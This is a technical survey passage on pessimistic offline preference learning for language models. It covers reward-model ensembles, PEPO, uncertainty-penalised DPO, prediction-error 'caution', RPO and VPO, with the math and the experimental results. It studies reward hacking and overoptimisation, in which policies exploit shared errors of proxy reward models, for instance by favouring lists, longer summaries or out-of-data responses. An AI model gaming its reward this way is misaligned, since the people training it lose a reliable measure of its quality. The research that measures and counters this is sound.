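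The setting involves sequences of actions, called trajectories. A language model's response is a trajectory in which each token is an action. Covering whole responses is a much stronger requirement than covering individual tokens. If the comparator gives each token of a 100-token response 1.1 times the probability that the data policy does, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole response is $1.1^{100}$, about 13,800.

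Good coverage of each step is enough in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at every step, but Zhan and colleagues prove that it is not enough when raters compare only whole trajectories. On some problems with good coverage at every step, every method's loss stays above a fixed positive constant however many comparisons it has, because a comparison of whole trajectories does not show which steps earned the preference.

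### Obstacles to running these methods on a language model

The linear estimator needs fixed features, but training changes a network's features along with its last layer. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term that depends on the reward's curvature and does not vanish as data accumulate. The policy step is also infeasible. The penalty applies to the average feature vector over all prompts, so one cannot optimise the policy separately for each prompt, and even a single prompt has too many possible responses to search.

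Zhu and colleagues suggest heuristics from offline reinforcement learning instead, and say their analysis gives a reason for penalties that keep the policy near its starting model. That reason is only partial, because a KL penalty does not depend on how many comparisons support each reward.

The method of Zhan and colleagues allows neural rewards, but for every candidate policy it must find the worst reward in the confidence set. They call this step computationally hard in general. As a practical version, they turn the constraint into a penalty with weight $\alpha$:

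$$\max_\pi\min_r\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^N\log P_r(o_i).$$

The policy and the reward model can then be trained in alternation. The policy moves towards responses with high reward. The reward model lowers the scores of the policy's responses and raises those of responses from $\mu$, while still fitting the labels. This is feasible, but the theorem covers the exact problem, which alternating gradient steps may not solve. Another approximation replaces the confidence set with a small ensemble of reward models.

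### The exponential cost of a wide reward range

The factor $\kappa$ looks harmless but can dominate these bounds. A label reveals a reward gap only through the win probability, and the logistic function is nearly flat when the gap is large. Its slope at gap $z$ is

$$\sigma'(z)=\frac{1}{2+e^z+e^{-z}},$$

which falls roughly like $e^{-z}$. Once a response wins almost every time, a further increase in its reward hardly changes the labels. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate the gap between two responses with a standard error of 0.5.

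| True gap | Win rate of the better response | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88,000 |

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor in existing guarantees to this flatness. They argue that large gaps are common in practice, for instance on questions with a single correct answer.

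The published bounds make the problem look worse than it is. In the table, the number of comparisons grows like $e^z$, whereas the bound of Zhan and colleagues grows like $e^{2r_{\max}}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the reward range. This bound is looser because its proof does not account for how little nearly certain outcomes vary. The guarantee for DPO that Viano and colleagues cite contains $e^{4R_{\max}}$ as well as the all-policy coefficient. In the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues, with the unspecified constant set to 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the radius $f$ falls below the 0.1-point advantage of response 4 only after about 50 million comparisons. Their simulations showed the benefit of pessimism with no more than 500.

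Even so, some exponential factor is unavoidable when the pairs are badly chosen. Suppose A is 10 points better than B, C is 9 points better than B, and the data compare each of them with B 1,000 times. With probability 84%, A and C both win every comparison. The data are then the same as if their rewards were swapped, so no method, pessimistic or greedy, can do better than guessing. The coverage is good, since A and C each make up a quarter of the recorded responses, but the comparisons give almost no information about which is better.

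Other pairs avoid the difficulty. If the data compare A with C directly, A wins 73% of the time, and 100 comparisons are usually enough to show that it is better. A chain of intermediate responses also helps. With five links that each have a gap of 2, about 950 comparisons are enough to estimate the total gap of 10 with a standard error of 0.5, while a direct comparison would need 88,000. Whether an offline learner can avoid the exponential factor therefore depends on whether its data happen to include comparisons between good responses of similar quality. Datasets that pair a strong model's response with a much weaker model's, as Olmo 3's do, are likely to contain few such comparisons.

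Chen and colleagues divide training into intervals and, in each one, collect new comparisons between the current policy and the policy from the end of the previous interval. Both policies improve as training proceeds, so the comparisons stay close, and the number needed grows only polynomially with the reward range. An offline method cannot choose which policies to compare in this way.

Viano and colleagues assume richer labels, in which each record also contains a rating gap, an estimate of how much better the winner is. A rating does not flatten out as the gap grows, and they prove that accurate ratings remove the exponential factor offline. They say the factor affects "all known ranking-only algorithms", which is not true of the online method of Chen and colleagues but is true of the offline guarantees described here. The guarantees of Viano and colleagues still hold with some noise in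 the ratings, but the benefit depends on how accurate the ratings are on the recorded pairs.

Zhan and colleagues consider a different kind of label, where raters compare single actions by how well things would go if the best policy were followed afterwards. The exponential factor then depends on how much one action can change the outcome, which may be far less than the reward range of a whole response. For a language model, however, raters would have to judge individual tokens by their best possible continuations. The bound also grows with the number of available actions, which here is the vocabulary size.

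## Ensembles and other estimates of uncertainty

Searching a confidence set of neural reward functions takes too much computation, so practical methods need a faster way to estimate which scores are reliable. They usually use an ensemble, a handful of models trained on the same task from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. The models should give a response similar scores if the comparisons are enough to determine its quality, and more varied scores if they are not. The method then penalises responses whose scores vary more.

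### From several scores to one

Let $r_1,\dots,r_L$ be $L$ reward models and $\bar r$ their average. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two pessimistic ways to combine them:

$$r_{\min}(x,y)=\min_i r_i(x,y),\qquad
r_{\text{var}}(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^L\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

The first is worst-case optimisation and the second is uncertainty-weighted optimisation. Either score replaces the single reward in PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling. Suppose five models score two responses as follows.

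| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| E | 3.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

A policy trained on the first model alone would favour E, which leads by 2 points. Averaging reduces the lead to 0.2, and both pessimistic scores put D ahead.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are special cases of one formula, in which $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty:

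$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^L e^{-r_i(x,y)/\beta}\Big).$$

This approaches the mean for large $\beta$ and the lowest score as $\beta$ approaches zero. Its expansion in powers of $1/\beta$ begins with the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, so the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ is a truncation that keeps only these two terms. The truncation is reasonable only when the spread of the scores is small compared with $\beta$. For response E at $\beta=1$, the full formula gives 0.87 and the truncation gives 0.72. At $\beta=0.1$, the full formula gives 0.52, but the truncation gives -3.62, far below any model's score.

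Taking a minimum is also sensitive to the arbitrary constant $f(x)$ that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined. If one model scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum is always that model's score, and the rest of the ensemble has no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls all the models towards a common zero. Averages do not have this problem, because a constant added to one model's rewards shifts the average equally for all responses to a prompt.

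### What reward-model ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 44 million. The five members of an ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the initial weights of their output layer and the order of the examples. Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped, because human raters often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons.

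In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Neither pessimistic score showed any overoptimisation, but the plain mean did under noisy labels, because one model's large overestimate can still pull the average up.

Under PPO, the pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered the final gold score considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members rose about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean score, but only about 20% when the variance penalty was added. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards responses that some members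 scored too highly. Four or five members were enough, and the ensemble's gains added to those from larger reward models and more data.

Eisenstein and colleagues got a less favourable result with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differ from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning. All 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

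Diversity from pretraining helped. With the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a pretraining-diverse ensemble beat those of the initial policy 90% of the time, against 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. The aggregation rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse than the alternatives overall, although it had worked well in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. The kind of error is a likely reason, since separate training runs may fit randomly flipped labels in different ways, but every run can learn raters' slight preference for long answers from the data.

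Eisenstein and colleagues found five such errors, in which every member of the ensemble rewarded the same change in the policy's output. About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's responses after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

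No aggregation rule can detect an error that all members of an ensemble share. Each member's score can be written as $r_i=r^*+b+e_i$, where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is the error common to all members and $e_i$ is the error particular to member $i$. The spread of the scores depends only on the $e_i$. If all members overrate lists by 2 points, so do the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised score. This is a serious weakness far from the training data, because similar networks tend to extrapolate in similar ways.

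*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the reward models in an ensemble have unbiased errors, a policy trained on the ensemble approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward as more models are added. Reward hacking persists if the models share errors.

Other work has tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three full reward models with one network that has three linear output layers. It reports similar gold scores for both, with one pass of training for the shared network and three for the full models. But linear output layers on a shared network can't differ much from one another. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises another comparison, which found that ensembles of low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights added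 to a frozen model, resist reward hacking better than ensembles of linear layers.

### PEPO: an ensemble of policies

Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), introduced by Barla and colleagues, applies the idea to DPO, so it needs no reward model. It also doesn't require knowing the data policy. It splits the comparisons into $L$ disjoint subsets and trains one policy $\pi_\ell$ on each, as a LoRA adapter on a shared frozen model. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because members trained on less were individually worse. Barla and colleagues accept that loss to make the members' errors more independent.

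Each member minimises a DPO loss with a shifted logistic function:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+s\big),\qquad s>0.$$

The shift $s$ lets the policy reach any given win probability with a smaller reward margin. In the theory, $s$ depends on the counts. If a response won $k$ of $n$ comparisons, its margin is the log-odds of $k/(n+2)$, as if it had lost two more. In the earlier example, response C won 3 of 4 comparisons, so its margin falls from 1.10 to 0. Response A won 73 of 100, so its margin falls only from 0.99 to 0.92. In the language-model experiments, $s$ was a constant 0.1, and changing it made no substantial difference. The main source of pessimism in those experiments is the minimum over ensemble members.

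PEPO takes that minimum over implicit rewards:

$$r^-(x,y)=\beta\min_{\ell}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\ell(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-c_\ell(x)\Big).$$

The number $c_\ell(x)$ is the member's average log-ratio on responses to the same prompt in the other members' data. It puts the members on a common zero, as the extra penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues does for reward models. Putting $r^-$ into the closed-form optimum $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ makes the reference policy cancel:

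$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y|x)=\frac{\min_\ell \pi_\ell(y|x)\,e^{-c_\ell(x)}}{\sum_{y'}\min_\ell \pi_\ell(y'|x)\,e^{-c_\ell(x)}}.$$

A response is likely under $\pi_{\text{out}}$ only if every member of the ensemble gives it a fair probability. As an example, we can take two members and three responses, with the constants set to zero.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Minimum | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
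| F | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| G | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| H | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging favours F, on the strength of one member. PEPO favours G.

### Sampling from the minimum

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it for a language model, but rejection sampling avoids the need to. The sampler draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability. If it rejects the response, it draws again. In the example, drawing from member 1, it accepts F one time in eight and always accepts G. The overall acceptance rate is the sum of the minima, 0.3, so ten draws have a more than 95% chance of producing an accepted response.

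The more the members diverge, the smaller that sum becomes. In Barla and colleagues' experiments, the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training went on, and the sampler kept hitting its limit of about 16 attempts. Evaluation on a benchmark of 805 prompts took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU. Replacing the minimum with the mean of the members' probabilities minus a tenth of their standard deviation raised the acceptance rate to about 80% and cut evaluation time to around 4 hours.

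The large-scale experiments use a faster, token-level approximation. It computes every member's probabilities for the next token, keeps the lowest for each token, and rescales them to sum to 1. It rejects nothing, and the same evaluation takes about 1.25 hours on an A100. The sum of the lowest log-ratios at each token can never exceed the lowest total for any one member, so the token-level reward estimate is at least as pessimistic as the original. Rescaling at each step loses some information, though. If the members agree on a first token but disagree about everything that could follow it, whole-response PEPO lowers the probability of that token, but the token-level version does not.

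### The theorem and the number of members

The guarantee covers finite sets of prompts $\mathcal X$ and responses $\mathcal Y$, with a separate probability for each response to each prompt. Let rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and set

$$L=\Big\lceil \tfrac72\log\frac{|\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|^2}{\delta}\Big\rceil.$$

According to the theorem of Barla and colleagues, with probability at least $1-\delta$ PEPO's KL-regularised value falls short of any comparator's by at most the smaller of

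$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\star e^{R}|\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\frac{C^\star_\infty e^{R}|\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|^2\log(1/\delta)}{\beta N},$$

up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R$. Here $C^\star$ is the comparator's single-policy concentrability coefficient, and $C^\star_\infty$ is the version that uses its largest probability ratio. The all-policy coefficient does not appear, and the method does not need to know $C^\star$. The second bound shrinks faster as data accumulate and is useful when the KL penalty is strong.

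The proof first shows that the estimated gaps are probably too low. For one pair of responses, the chance that all $L$ adjusted win rates are at or above the true one is at most $e^{-2L/7}$, so 11 members are enough to bring it below 5%. The three-term argument for pessimistic learners then removes the all-policy coefficient. The last step gives a bound on the mean squared estimation error that grows in proportion to $L^2$, partly because each member is trained on only $N/L$ comparisons. The best $L$ is therefore the smallest that secures pessimism, since more members only make the estimates noisier.

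One step of the proof assumes, without enough argument, that each member can match the adjusted win rate of every pair separately. With three responses there are three margins, but a policy can set only two of them freely, because the margin between the first and third responses is the sum of the other two.

With $10^{470}$ possible responses, the theorem's formula also gives an ensemble size of more than 7,500, far more than the two to four members used in the experiments. With three members ($L=3$), the bound on the chance of failure for a single pair is 42%. The experiments did support the theorem's qualitative advice. In a simulated problem with 20 responses, an ensemble of three learned fastest. For the two 7-billion-parameter language models, two members were enough to prevent a decline, and a larger ensemble did worse. Llama needed three members to prevent a decline.

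### PEPO's results and limits

Barla and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback and evaluated them on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, and stopping at the lowest validation loss missed the peak. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. The table compares token-level PEPO with chi-squared preference optimisation, which penalises large probability ratios, and with DPO plus a supervised loss. It shows how often the model from each method's best epoch beat the initial model.

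| Initial model | PEPO | Chi-squared preference optimisation | DPO with a supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

PEPO's lead over chi-squared preference optimisation is about two and a half standard errors for each model. These errors measure only variation between prompts, because all the runs used one random seed. Comparing each method at its best epoch helps any method that later declines, so it should not favour PEPO.

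Barla and colleagues' explanation is that the rival methods need a known data policy, which UltraFeedback does not provide. A simulation with three responses supports this. The data policy chose the best response 93% of the time, but the reference policy put 99.95% of its probability on a poor one. Chi-squared preference optimisation treated the best response as uncertain because the reference policy rarely produced it. PEPO found the best response once there were enough comparisons. When the reference policy matched the data policy, both methods beat DPO.

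PEPO's adapters add only 0.5% to 1.5% to the model's parameters, and training four members in parallel, each on a quarter of the data, cut the time per epoch for the Llama model from 3.6 hours to 0.9. Generation takes more compute, because each token requires a pass through every member. PEPO also produces a sampling procedure with no single trained checkpoint, so it suits the last stage of training but cannot provide the starting model for a later one, such as the reinforcement learning that follows DPO in Olmo 3. There is no guarantee yet for general policy classes, in which what the model learns about one prompt affects its answers to others. Barla and colleagues call this the most important open question.

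### Adding uncertainty to DPO

Another option is to keep a single policy and change its loss. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that some outside source, such as a reward-model ensemble, supplies an uncertainty $u(x,y)$ for each recorded response. Replacing the reward $r$ with $r-u$ in the KL-regularised objective and repeating the DPO derivation gives

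$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+u(x,y_w)-u(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the labels support a reward gap of 1.1 and the uncertainties are 1.0 for the winner and 0.3 for the loser, the policy learns a gap of only 0.4. When both responses are equally uncertain, the penalty cancels, however large it is.

To avoid the cancellation, Houliston and colleagues also try multiplying the reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength. The loss then multiplies each implicit reward by $e^{u/\tau}$. This version did better in their tests, but its justification is weaker. It shrinks negative rewards towards zero, which raises the reward of an uncertain bad response. The prompt-dependent term $\beta\log Z(x)$ also no longer cancels, but the loss leaves it out.

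They trained GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, on Anthropic's dialogue data and used five reward models to estimate the uncertainties. On 500 test prompts, the mean reward was -0.001 for DPO, 0.021 for the best subtractive version and 0.099 for the best multiplicative one, with standard errors of about 0.011. The supervised model scored -0.026 before DPO, so DPO had hardly improved it. The reward models that scored the responses were only 67% accurate on held-out comparisons. The method itself is also limited, because the penalty applies only to responses in the dataset, whereas overoptimisation arises mostly from responses outside it.

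In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) penalise every response. They assume that the true reward lies within $\kappa(x,y)$ of its estimate and optimise for the worst case, which is the estimate minus $\kappa(x,y)$. Because the optimum has a closed form, the robust policy is the DPO policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1. A developer can therefore apply the correction to a finished DPO model without retraining it.

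They compute $\kappa$ from the graph that links responses by their comparisons. Each comparison acts as an electrical connection, so a response with few links to the rest has high resistance and a large $\kappa$. For A, B and C, with 100 comparisons between A and B and 4 between B and C, $\kappa$ is 1.9 times as large for C as for A, whereas the ratio of the standard errors was five. The ratio is smaller for $\kappa$ because it measures the uncertainty in each reward relative to the average of all three, and C's poorly known reward makes that average uncertain too.

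In a gridworld, a simple simulated environment, robust DPO earned 6.9% more reward than DPO and broke 73% fewer constraints. The graph is of little use for a language model, because a response the policy has just written has not been compared with any other. Ahmed and colleagues therefore replaced it with a score based on how clearly the DPO model separates the two responses in a pair. On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, this widened the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses from 21.97 to as much as 23.05, but accuracy stayed at 58%, so the language-model test gives no evidence of better responses.

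### Prediction error as a measure of uncertainty

An ensemble can miss a strange response if all its members overrate it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure strangeness directly. They train a small network $P_\theta$ to predict the internal activations $T$ of a frozen reward model on typical responses from the policy. The predictions should be accurate on responses like those and poor on unusual ones. In best-of-$N$ sampling, their method picks the response with the highest

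$$\hat r(x,y)-w\,\big\|P_\theta(x,y)-T(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this caution, because it reverses a technique from reinforcement learning known as curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching states it predicts badly. Training the predictor takes prompts and sampled responses but no preference labels, and the policy itself does not change.

The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a predictor trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when one response is chosen from 512.

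| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% with fewer samples and then declined, while caution prevented most of the decline. Yu and colleagues also prove that, for linear rewards and under strong assumptions, caution's advantage over ordinary best-of-$N$ grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$.

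The choice of prediction target matters. On GSM8K with 512 samples, predicting the outputs of a random network, a common form of curiosity, reached at most 74.9%, while predicting the reward model's activations reached 81.0% in the same comparison. A more accurate predictor is not necessarily better. One with about half the prediction error of a simpler design ended at 80.2%, compared with 82.2% for the simpler design, apparently because it also predicted unusual responses well.

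On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most predictable response and ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model made selection worse there, and penalising unfamiliar responses helped mainly by overriding it. Part of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 responses was a long, wrong solution that did not follow the required answer format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another problem, the response ranked first under the penalty was short, correct and in the right format. A correct answer in an unusual style would receive the same penalty as the wrong one, because prediction error measures how unfamiliar a response is, not whether the reward model has overrated it.

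## A worst-case reward that becomes a supervised loss

An ensemble method looks for unfavourable rewards among a handful of trained models. Another approach searches a whole class of reward functions for the worst one that still fits the data. Most of this search is done algebraically, so only a single policy has to be trained, using the DPO loss plus ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a chosen set of responses.

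### The max-min problem

The approach needs a baseline policy $\pi_b$, a fixed distribution of responses against which to measure other policies. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, look for the policy whose advantage over this baseline is largest under the least favourable reward:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r}\ \Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

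Here $\mathcal L(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model. For each policy, the inner minimisation finds the reward that makes the policy look worst relative to the baseline. A reward that contradicts the labels has a higher $\mathcal L(r)$, so the data limit how bad the worst case can be. A small $\eta$ keeps the reward close to the maximum-likelihood estimate, and a larger $\eta$ makes the method more pessimistic. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels the prompt-dependent constant that comparisons cannot determine.

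This is close to the penalised problem that Zhan and colleagues suggested as a practical version of their method. Liu and colleagues add the KL penalty, which the derivation below needs, and a guarantee. With $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ and $\eta$ also proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, the exact solution falls short of any comparator $\pi$ by at most a constant times

$$\frac{(1+e^{R})^2\,(C_r^2+1)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt N},$$

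up to a factor for the size of the reward class. $R$ is the reward range, and $C_r$ is the coverage coefficient of Zhan and colleagues with $\pi_b$ as the reference distribution. This is a single-policy guarantee. The coefficient appears squared because the choice of $\eta$ does not use it.

### Swapping the order

Liu and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum instead of solving this problem by alternating updates. The reward then comes first, and the policy is the best response to it. The two orders give the same answer under conditions discussed below.

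Once the reward is fixed, the best policy is the closed-form optimum $\pi_r$ from the DPO derivation, and its KL-regularised value is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. Writing the baseline's reward in terms of $\pi_r$, as DPO does, makes $Z_r$ cancel:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\min_r\max_\pi\ \eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\mathcal L(r)\\
=\ &\min_r\ \eta\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_r(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r]\big)+\mathcal L(r) && \text{best policy for } r\\
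=\ &\min_r\ -\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]+\mathcal L(r) && \text{substitute for } r
\end{aligned}
$$

The reference probability in the first term is a constant and drops out. The second term becomes the DPO loss, by the same change of variables as in DPO itself. With a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, the result is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RPO}}(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_b}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

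The new term is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from the baseline. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO) and use the winning responses in the dataset as the baseline.

### How a supervised term expresses uncertainty

Nothing in the new term counts comparisons, yet it does take the amount of data into account. Consider one prompt and a policy that can set every probability freely. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

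$$\pi(y)=\pi_b(y)+\frac{W(y)-\hat W(y)}{\eta N},$$

where $W(y)$ is the number of comparisons that $y$ won and $\hat W(y)$ is the number of wins that the implicit reward predicts for it. A response that appears in no comparison has $W=\hat W=0$, so it keeps exactly its baseline probability. If the policy made such a response more likely than the baseline does, the worst-case reward for it could be arbitrarily low without contradicting any label. If the policy made it less likely, the worst-case reward could be arbitrarily high.

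The earlier example, in which A beat B in 73 of 100 comparisons and C beat B in 3 of 4, shows the effect. With equal reference probabilities, $\beta=0.1$ and $\eta N=10$, the supervised term has a weight of 1 against the DPO loss summed over all 104 comparisons.

| Loss | Probability of A | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26% | 74% |
| DPO plus supervised term, all three responses equally likely in the baseline | 64% | 36% |
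| DPO plus supervised term, winners as the baseline | 93% | 7% |

B gets almost nothing in any row. DPO favours C because of its three wins. With the uniform baseline, C stays near its baseline probability of 33% because four comparisons can hardly change it, while a hundred comparisons change A's probability a lot. The winners' baseline favours A even more, partly for a reason unrelated to uncertainty. A supplied 73 of the 104 winning responses, mainly because it took part in more comparisons.

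### The falling probability of preferred responses

DPO often makes the winner less likely as well as the loser. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the winner's probability can fall almost to zero if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy is flexible enough to fit each pair separately. The DPO loss then reaches its minimum whenever every loser's probability is zero and every winner's is above zero, however small, so nearly all the probability may go to responses outside the data. A larger $\beta$ slows the approach to such a solution but does not rule it out.

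They also analyse a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, trained on one preference pair. Gradient descent on the DPO loss steadily lowers an upper bound on the winner's probability. The response that gains probability relative to the winner is a string of one repeated word, the one that most distinguishes the winner from the loser. The effect is stronger when the winner and loser are similar.

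Liu and colleagues give a smaller example with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single record in which $a$ beat $b$. DPO only requires $\pi(b)=0$, so a policy that gives $c$ half the probability is a valid solution. Adding the supervised loss on winners moves all the probability to $a$. If the baseline were the reference policy, which gives $c$ a probability of 0.1, the formula above would keep $c$ at 0.1.

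In the gradient, $\beta$ scales each pair's contribution to DPO without changing its direction. The supervised term adds a separate push towards the winner, which does not fade as the margin grows. At $\eta=0.005$, the value Liu and colleagues chose, this push is initially a hundredth as strong as DPO's push on the winner. It exceeds DPO's push only once the implicit reward gives the winner a 99.5% chance of being preferred. The term therefore matters mostly late in training, on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, which is also when DPO tends to drift.

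### RPO's results

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, copying the set-up of two public DPO models from the Zephyr series. One started from Mistral and used UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 prompts. The other started from Gemma and used a mixed dataset of about 7,000 pairs. In both runs, the preferred responses kept a notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO, as expected, since RPO's added term directly rewards this.

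Response quality is a better test. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, and win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

| Model and benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemma, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
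| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

RPO is ahead of DPO in every comparison, but most of the improvement over the starting model comes from DPO. In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. The standard error with 150 prompts is about 4 points, so neither result on its own rules out a tie.

### VPO and the change of sign

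Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reached almost the same loss independently. Their method, VPO, starts from the reward model. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood but adds a penalty on the value that the best policy could achieve under that reward:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\ \Big\{N\mathcal L(r)+\alpha\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

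Among rewards that fit the labels about equally well, the method selects one with a lower optimal value. Adding a constant to a reward would change this value without changing the fit, so Cen and colleagues require the average reward to be zero under a "calibration policy", which serves as $\pi_b$. The same algebra then gives the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on responses from the calibration policy. If that policy is the reference policy, the extra term is the forward KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. The usual KL penalty instead averages over the trained policy's responses. The forward KL becomes very large when the trained policy gives almost no probability to a response that the reference policy often gives.

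For online training, VPO changes the sign of $\alpha$, so it favours reward functions that give the policy a higher value, and training pushes the policy away from the calibration responses. If a reward estimate is too optimistic, the next round of labels can correct it. Offline training has no later labels to correct the error, so the same uncertainty requires the opposite sign.

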